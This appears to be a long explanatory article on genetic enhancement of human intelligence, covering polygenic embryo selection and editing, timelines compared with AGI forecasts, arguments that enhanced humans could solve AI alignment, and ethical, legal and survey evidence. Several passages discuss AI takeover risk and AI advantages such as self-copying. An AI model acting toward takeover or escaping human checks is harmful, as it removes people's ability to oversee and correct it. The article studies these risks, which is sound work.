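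Another argument for enhancement comes from the fear that AI will be catastrophic. Hsu told The Latecomer that some AI researchers think smarter humans would have a better chance of solving alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He doubts that anyone can solve it rigorously, because training a huge network resembles evolving a brain and nobody can fully predict the result. He is also less troubled than most by the prospect of failure. He asked "how much persistence do you want for these ape-like things?" and said that AGIs would in some sense be humanity's descendants.

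Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, is far more alarmed. He and Nate Soares want to halt frontier AI development and then, among other things, make people smarter, as they explain in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from an appealing but wrong one, much as alchemists could not tell that they did not understand metals. Failed experiments correct such errors in most sciences, but the first serious error with a superintelligence might kill everyone.

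Yudkowsky and Soares argue against having AI solve the alignment problem, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They suggest that people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. Such people would need to be good enough to design a superintelligence whose workings they understood, but would not have to become superintelligent themselves.

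Benson-Tilsen's survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), gives a target of many people with intelligence 7 SD above the mean, a level about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He sees no reason to accept the extra risk of going further. His case therefore depends much less on Hsu's arithmetic than the figure of 100 SD suggests, because even the most pessimistic row of the table in the first section allows about 7 SD.

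He compares several ways of getting there:

- Editing the brain cells of adults would add at most 2 or 3 SD, by his optimistic estimate, because many of the relevant genes have finished their work by adulthood.
- Electrodes could link distant parts of a brain, or two brains, but current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and he thinks a large effect would need more than a million. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.
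- Emulating a brain on a computer might work, but a partial success could itself produce a dangerous AI, and the copy's values might drift from those of any human.
- Germline engineering is "the way that will work".

For the last of these, he starts from a polygenic score that explains more than 12% of the variance in IQ. The correlation between score and trait is the square root of that, or about a third, so a genome 10 SD above average on the score should be about 3.3 SD above average in IQ, a gain of 50 points. That is less than half the gain a child of average parents would need to reach his target. The rest would require more predictive scores or exceptional parents. He thinks the main technical obstacle is epigenetic. An edited cell must carry the right chemical marks on its DNA to develop into a healthy baby, and scientists do not yet know how to put them there reliably.

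In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that adult methods are unlikely to be faster. Each trial would take months or years and yield one data point, and researchers cannot measure gains in human-like intelligence in animals. Geneticists already have data from living people, so he thinks they can probably skip testing the whole process from embryo to adult. This is the weakest step in his case, because those data include nobody at 7 SD.

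### The twenty-year delay

A child conceived early in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047. In the table, conception and birth are assumed to fall in the same year. The only method parents can use today is embryo selection, which might add about 7 IQ points, so the people Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen have in mind would come later.

| Year of conception | What might be possible by then | Year the child turns 20 | Age in 2050 |
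|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Embryo selection, already on sale | 2047 | 23 |
| 2032 | Many edits at once, on Hsu's 2022 estimate | 2052 | 18 |
| 2055 | Polygenic editing, at the outer limit of the 2025 forecast by Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues | 2075 | Not yet born |

Most forecasts for AI give earlier dates. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The child conceived in 2027 would be two at the end of that period.

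The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. A person 7 SD above average would be well ahead of a 90th-percentile professional, so enhanced researchers might still be useful after AI reaches that level. But on Hsu's estimate for editing, the oldest of them would be leaving school in 2050.

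Advocates of enhancement largely accept this. Benson-Tilsen writes that if AGI comes within 15 years, germline engineering is "almost totally useless". GeneSmith, who wrote *How to Make Superbabies* under that pseudonym and runs a gene-editing startup, puts the chance that AI takes over before the first enhanced generation grows up at more than 50%. GeneSmith calls enhancement a "backup plan" and expects it to matter in perhaps 10 to 20% of possible futures, those in which AGI is slow to build or is delayed by a war or an AI disaster.

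Benson-Tilsen's reply is that even a small chance of having enough time is worth a lot. Suppose that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is h, that its arrival would be fatal, and that enhanced people will eventually remove the danger. If they do so in year 40 instead of year 50, the risk of extinction falls by

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰.

At h = 5%, the benefit is about 5 percentage points, and at 10%, about 1. Either would be enormous for a field with so few people in it. But the result is very sensitive to h. At 20% a year, which gives AGI roughly an even chance of arriving within three years, the benefit drops to about 0.01 percentage points. Even at 5%, the world has only a 13% chance of reaching year 40 without AGI, and the calculation assumes that enhanced people would then succeed.

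A pause in AI development would change these numbers more than any likely advance in genetics, but it would have to be long. If a pause began in 2027 and editing was ready in 2032, the first edited children would be 25 in 2057. Yudkowsky and Soares want many enhanced researchers to have "years or decades" to work on alignment, and allowing ten years for that work would extend the pause to 2067. They say that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032 and cannot succeed alongside an AI race.

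A five-year pause would therefore be useful only as a head start. Benson-Tilsen questions the point of a pause that nobody uses to work toward a lasting solution, and he counts getting enhancement a year sooner as equal to extending the pause by a year. This is a reasonable argument for starting the research early, but it gives no reason to expect a 40-year halt. The plan depends on such a halt unless AGI turns out to be much harder to build than most forecasters now think.

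### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Bostrom's observation that enhanced people would bring machine superintelligence closer is also an objection to using them for safety, since many of them might work on making AI more powerful. Benson-Tilsen answers this objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. He first applies a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence probably helps. But someone who thinks a shortage of talent is slowing AI down can reply that lower intelligence would reduce the risk, because a less intelligent humanity might never build AGI.

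His better argument is that building a safe AI depends more on ideas than building a dangerous one does. People trying to build a powerful AI can learn from repeated failures, but those trying to build a safe one may get only one attempt, so they must understand the problem beforehand. Greater intelligence should improve that kind of foresight. He also expects smarter researchers to see the danger more clearly and to be harder for their colleagues to dismiss, although he concedes that very smart people can deceive themselves.

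The importance of this objection depends on when AGI arrives and whether AI development is restrained. Under a strict halt, enhanced people would have no frontier AI projects to join. If AGI arrives within 15 years, they will be too young to speed it up. They could do harm mainly if AI progress is slow and unrestrained, which is also when Hsu's feedback loop would have time to work.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks enhancement could compete with AI for public support. If millions of gifted people were already curing diseases and inventing new technology, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI for the same benefits. He presumes the effect would be fairly small, because many AI developers want money, power or status and would find another justification for building it.

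Software has advantages that genetic enhancement cannot match. *The Problem*, published by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists speed, larger working memory and the possibility of redesign after deployment. A company can start another copy of a successful model whenever it has the hardware, whereas another cohort of gifted people takes two decades to raise. Enhancement is therefore a poor way to compete with AI. But the same limits make enhanced people less dangerous than AI, since a human brain cannot copy itself or quickly rewrite its own design.

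Enhanced humans should also have more familiar motives than an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", because enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else. This argument applies to modest enhancement, but it would be much less convincing for someone 30 standard deviations above the mean, let alone 100.

Human motives are not always good, either. A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* pointed out that people often mistreat animals they consider less intelligent, and that enhanced people might see everyone else the same way. Another replied that people with IQs above 160 have not written off those below 100. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable fear, but they think the risk is manageable if the people chosen are already visibly altruistic, their intelligence increases slowly and they work in well-designed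 institutions.

The first two conditions suit adults, but germline engineering cannot meet them, because nobody can observe an embryo's character and its genome is changed before the person exists. Benson-Tilsen instead wants the technology to reach many families. He expects wisdom and sanity to be harder to enhance than intelligence, and hopes that some of the children will have those qualities by chance.

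## What are the ethical objections, and how are they answered?

One of the most serious objections, which Hsu raised himself, is that genetic engineering could increase inequality. At the end of his 2014 Nautilus essay, he wrote that "the rich and powerful will be the first beneficiaries". He thought some countries would almost certainly allow it and wealthy people from elsewhere would travel to them. He believed many countries would eventually make it a voluntary part of national health care, because the alternative was "inequality of a kind never before experienced in human history".

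The rich already have a small head start. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families now pay for a possible genetic advantage that others cannot buy.

In 2022 Patel put a harder version of the objection to Hsu. The children of exceptional parents tend to fall back toward the average, which limits how different families become. If rich families could cancel this effect by selecting embryos, and their successful children could afford still more selection, society might split into two groups that kept growing more different. Hsu accepted this as a "fair concern" and said the result could be "grotesque, huge inequality". He also said that Americans already tolerate a country in which many people have no health care, but that doesn't justify adding another inequality. His better answer was that a public health system could offer below-average families more embryos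 to choose from, or more aggressive edits, which he compared to taxing inheritances.

The IQ gap between families that use embryo selection and those that don't would depend largely on whom the selected children marry. Suppose that selection adds 7 IQ points per generation, roughly the gain from choosing among ten embryos today, and that genetic effects simply add up. If each selected child has children with an unselected person of average ability, the next generation inherits half the lead, and selection adds another 7 points. The lead goes from 7 points to 10.5, then 12.25, and never passes 14. If selected people marry only each other, the lead grows by 7 points every generation and reaches 35 after five. People already tend to choose partners of similar intelligence, so the real figure would fall in between.

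Free access alone would not close existing gaps. Hsu told Patel that the parents' own ability makes little difference to the gain, so offering everyone the same service would raise everyone by about the same amount. Take-up would also be uneven, and Hsu thought that IVF might never account for more than 10 or 20% of the population. Today's scores also work less well for people without European ancestry. His answer therefore depends on his proposal to give some families more help, which is also the hardest part to put into practice because officials would have to decide which families count as below average.

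### Would everyone pay and nobody gain?

Some advantages depend on having more of something than other people. In *The Case Against Perfection*, the philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) discusses parents who give growth hormone to healthy children. If some children become taller, others become relatively shorter and may seek treatment too, until everyone has paid and nobody has gained an advantage. Sandel does not think this objection is decisive, since a government could subsidise the treatment for the poor and tax it for the rich.

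Intelligence, like height, can give one person an advantage over another, but it can also benefit other people. Hsu's essay cites a long-running study of gifted children, all in the top 1% of ability. Those in the top fifth of that group were six times as likely as those in the bottom fifth to have earned a patent by middle age, and almost eight times as likely to have tenure in science or engineering at a leading US university. Tenured posts are limited, so one person's gain is often another's loss, but a useful invention benefits people who had no part in it. The study shows a correlation, not what would happen if enhancement raised everyone's scores, but it gives some reason to think that the gains would not all cancel out.

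Embryo screening would burden women in any case, because it requires IVF, which involves hormone injections and an operation to collect eggs. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, found that 30% of about 1,400 US adults would probably or definitely consider IVF just to get their embryos screened. A woman who could conceive without IVF might feel she had to go through it so that her child would not fall behind.

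### Eugenics without coercion

In *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, Ball (2026) applies the word to a company that lets parents pick the embryo they find most genetically acceptable. Eugenics was the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children, and twentieth-century governments sterilised people in its name.

Hsu's reply to Patel was mostly historical. He said that progressives such as the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger once supported eugenics, and that the Chinese term for it still has a positive meaning. These examples show that attitudes vary, but they do not show that the critics are wrong.

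In June 2020 the graduate employees' union at Michigan State University called for Hsu's removal as vice-president for research, accusing him of promoting eugenics and scientific racism on his blog and in interviews. Hsu denied the charges and said his critics had misrepresented him, while supporters defended him on grounds of academic freedom. He resigned the post that month at the request of the university's president but remained a professor.

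Philosophers have developed a stronger defence, which Sandel sets out before rejecting it. Nicholas Agar argues that the old eugenicists wanted the state to impose one ideal, whereas a "liberal eugenics" would leave the choice to parents. Allen Buchanan and three other bioethicists argue that eugenics was wrong because of the burdens it placed on the weak and the poor, whom governments sterilised and segregated. They think genetic improvement could be acceptable, and perhaps a duty, if its benefits and burdens were fairly shared.

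Sandel responds by comparing two sperm banks. Robert Graham, a philanthropist, opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in 1980 to breed cleverer people from the sperm of Nobel laureates. California Cryobank has no such mission, but it recruits near Harvard, MIT and Stanford and accepts fewer than 5% of applicants because its customers want such donors. Sandel argues that anyone who objects to the first bank should object to the second, since both turn children into products of deliberate design.

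The two banks have similar results, but neither sterilised anyone. Voluntary selection lacks the worst feature of historical eugenics, and sharing the name "eugenics" doesn't settle whether it is wrong. But Hsu's remedy for inequality weakens this defence. A government that pays for selection must decide which traits to pay for, and if it offers extra edits to families with low scores, it is no longer neutral about what sort of children people should have.

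### What parents owe a child

In a 2001 article, *Procreative Beneficence*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life, based on the available information. He applied this to intelligence as well as disease, and would allow such selection in some cases even if it increased social inequality. He also defended parents' freedom to choose, and thought that others could try to persuade them but must not force them.

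Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, replied in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007) that Savulescu confuses having a reason with having an obligation. Even very good parents don't do everything they believe would be best for their children. This is a sound objection to the duty, but not to the weaker claim that a couple who already have ten embryos and a reliable score have some reason to look at it. The reason is much weaker for a couple who would have to start IVF to get a score.

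One objection is that children cannot consent to having their genes selected or edited. Sandel doesn't think this is a good objection, because no child chooses its genes, and the alternative to a parent's choice is a genetic lottery. Embryo selection can also be defended on the grounds that this child would not exist if the parents had picked another embryo, so it is hard to say that the choice made the child worse off. That defence doesn't apply to editing, because the same embryo could have developed without the edit. A mistake can therefore harm someone who would otherwise have been healthy, and that person's descendants may inherit it.

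Sandel himself objects to parents' wish to control what a child is like to begin with, which he thinks would damage their relationship with the child even if the child turned out well. He values what the theologian William May calls an "openness to the unbidden," meaning that parents have to love the children they get, whom they don't choose as they choose friends and spouses. He accepts that parents should treat illness and develop a child's talents.

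He also expects parents to bear more responsibility, because once they can choose a trait, others can blame them for not choosing it. Fechtel similarly argues that companies such as Herasight push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main US fertility society, describes two other ways scores could affect a family in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025). Parents might encourage or restrict a child's activities to match a prediction. If they use the best-ranked embryo first, they may also come to see later children as less healthy. ASRM was discussing disease, but ranking embryos by predicted intelligence could cause the same problem for younger siblings.

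Defenders of enhancement reply that ambitious parents already pay for tutors, private schools and tennis camps. Sandel agrees that this is similar to enhancement and concludes that high-pressure parenting is wrong too. His position is consistent, but it weakens any case for a ban, since few people want to outlaw tutors. His objection also applies less to today's technology than to Hsu's maximal genome. The gain from choosing among ten embryos is smaller than the ordinary variation between siblings, so parents who select an embryo will still have a child they did not design. The greater danger may be that these parents expect more control over how the child turns out than selection gives them.

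### The message to disabled people

Rejecting an embryo because of a likely disability can seem to imply that people with that disability should not have been born. Savulescu answers by separating the condition from the person. A woman who takes folic acid to reduce the risk of spina bifida is not insulting anyone who has it, and a society can try to prevent a condition while treating people who live with it as equals.

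This reply is stronger against the charge of insult than against practical concerns. ASRM warns that selection could contribute to discrimination, and that research funding and clinical experience with a condition could shrink as fewer people are born with it. Better support for disabled people would reduce the harm, but embryo selection doesn't guarantee that support.

Intelligence also has no clear point at which a disadvantage becomes a disability. Sandel quotes James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA: "If you really are stupid, I would call that a disease." Someone will always be at the bottom of the range, however far the average rises. Sandel fears that successful people would stop seeing their talents as luck and come to regard those at the bottom as "unfit" and in need of "eugenic repair" instead of help. They would be wrong, because a child with selected genes would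 have done no more to earn them than anyone else, but they might think this way anyway. On Patel's podcast, Hsu, who says he favours a fairly egalitarian society, asked his critics whether they wouldn't want families whose children struggle at school to be able to "fix it for the next generation". He meant this generously, but it is close to the attitude that worries Sandel.

### Selling uncertain predictions

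People going through IVF are often anxious, and even an accurate risk figure can mislead them. ASRM gives the example of type 1 diabetes. Embryo selection might reduce the risk by 35%, but the disease affects only 0.34% of the US population, so the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points. Patients might reject usable embryos or go through extra rounds of IVF for so small a benefit. A prediction of adult IQ is even harder to judge, because patients will wait two decades to find out whether it was right.

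Hsu replies that couples in IVF must choose an embryo somehow. Most already have their embryos tested for chromosomal abnormalities, and a polygenic report needs only some extra computing on the same data. "Are you really not going to look at that report?" he asked Patel. ASRM agrees that patients' choices deserve respect but says autonomy alone doesn't justify widespread use of an unproven test. Hsu's argument is strongest for couples who understand how little the scores predict.

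### Professional guidance and the law

In December 2025 ASRM concluded that polygenic embryo screening was not ready for clinical use. It wants the screening confined to research overseen by an ethics board, and says nobody should use it to select traits such as intelligence. In 2024 ACMG, the US professional body for medical geneticists, noted that few published studies supported the tests. The European societies for human genetics and for human reproduction also consider clinical use premature.

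None of this binds companies in the United States. Furrer and colleagues point out that no regulation there limits which outcomes companies may screen for. In the UK, embryo selection is legal only to avoid serious inherited illness. The NHS's Genomics Education Programme quotes the fertility regulator's warning that a clinic offering polygenic screening could lose its licence and face criminal charges. China forbids choosing a child's sex without a medical reason, but *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* cites evidence that polygenic screening has taken place there. Singapore doesn't permit polygenic screening.

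Hsu predicted to Patel that such rules would be hard to enforce, because parents could send the genetic data to a company abroad. British couples now do this. In BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, the embryologist Cristina Hickman doubts that a judge would make a patient accept an embryo other than the one she asked for. BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* argues that the law makes patients less safe, because they have a right to their embryos' data and can legally buy scores overseas, but British clinicians are not allowed to help them interpret the results. This is a good argument for allowing counselling, though a country could allow it without letting its own clinics sell the scores.

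The law on heritable editing is stricter. Britain prohibits implanting an edited embryo. The US Congress has repeatedly renewed a budget clause, first passed in 2015, that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable editing. China jailed He Jiankui and in 2021 made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing. ISCT (2025), the international society that led the call, cited the lack of safety evidence, how few cases would need editing, and the lack of global agreement on the ethics. The chair of its ethics committee also warned of an "underground or overt market" for enhancement. The groups repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable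 Genome Editing* (2025), after reports of companies trying to normalise such editing. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the moratorium has no legal force.

### What the public would choose

Rules like Britain's assume a clear line between avoiding disease and choosing traits. In a study published in August 2026, Edmond Awad, Savulescu and colleagues tested whether the public draws the same line. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* describes the study. The researchers divided 1,467 US adults, matched to the national population by quotas, into two groups. One group said whether they would test embryos for each of four attributes. The other saw information about pairs of embryos and chose between the two embryos in each pair.

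| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of choosing an embryo with a raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

On average, people were more willing to test for the two medical conditions. Once they had the information, they avoided a raised risk of low IQ more strongly than a raised risk of vision impairment. The same study with 623 adults in China found a similar pattern.

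Savulescu has supported selection for 25 years, but the journal approved the design and analysis before the team collected any data. The more important limitation is that the choices were hypothetical and the study presented every prediction as equally clear, when real scores for behaviour are much weaker predictors between siblings.

Approval also depends on what a survey asks. Furrer and colleagues found that 72% of their respondents approved of polygenic screening in general, but only 37% approved of it for intelligence. Awad's team thinks much of the difference between its survey and earlier ones may arise because it asked about avoiding low IQ, while the others asked about selecting for high IQ. A clinic that ranks embryos by predicted IQ does both.
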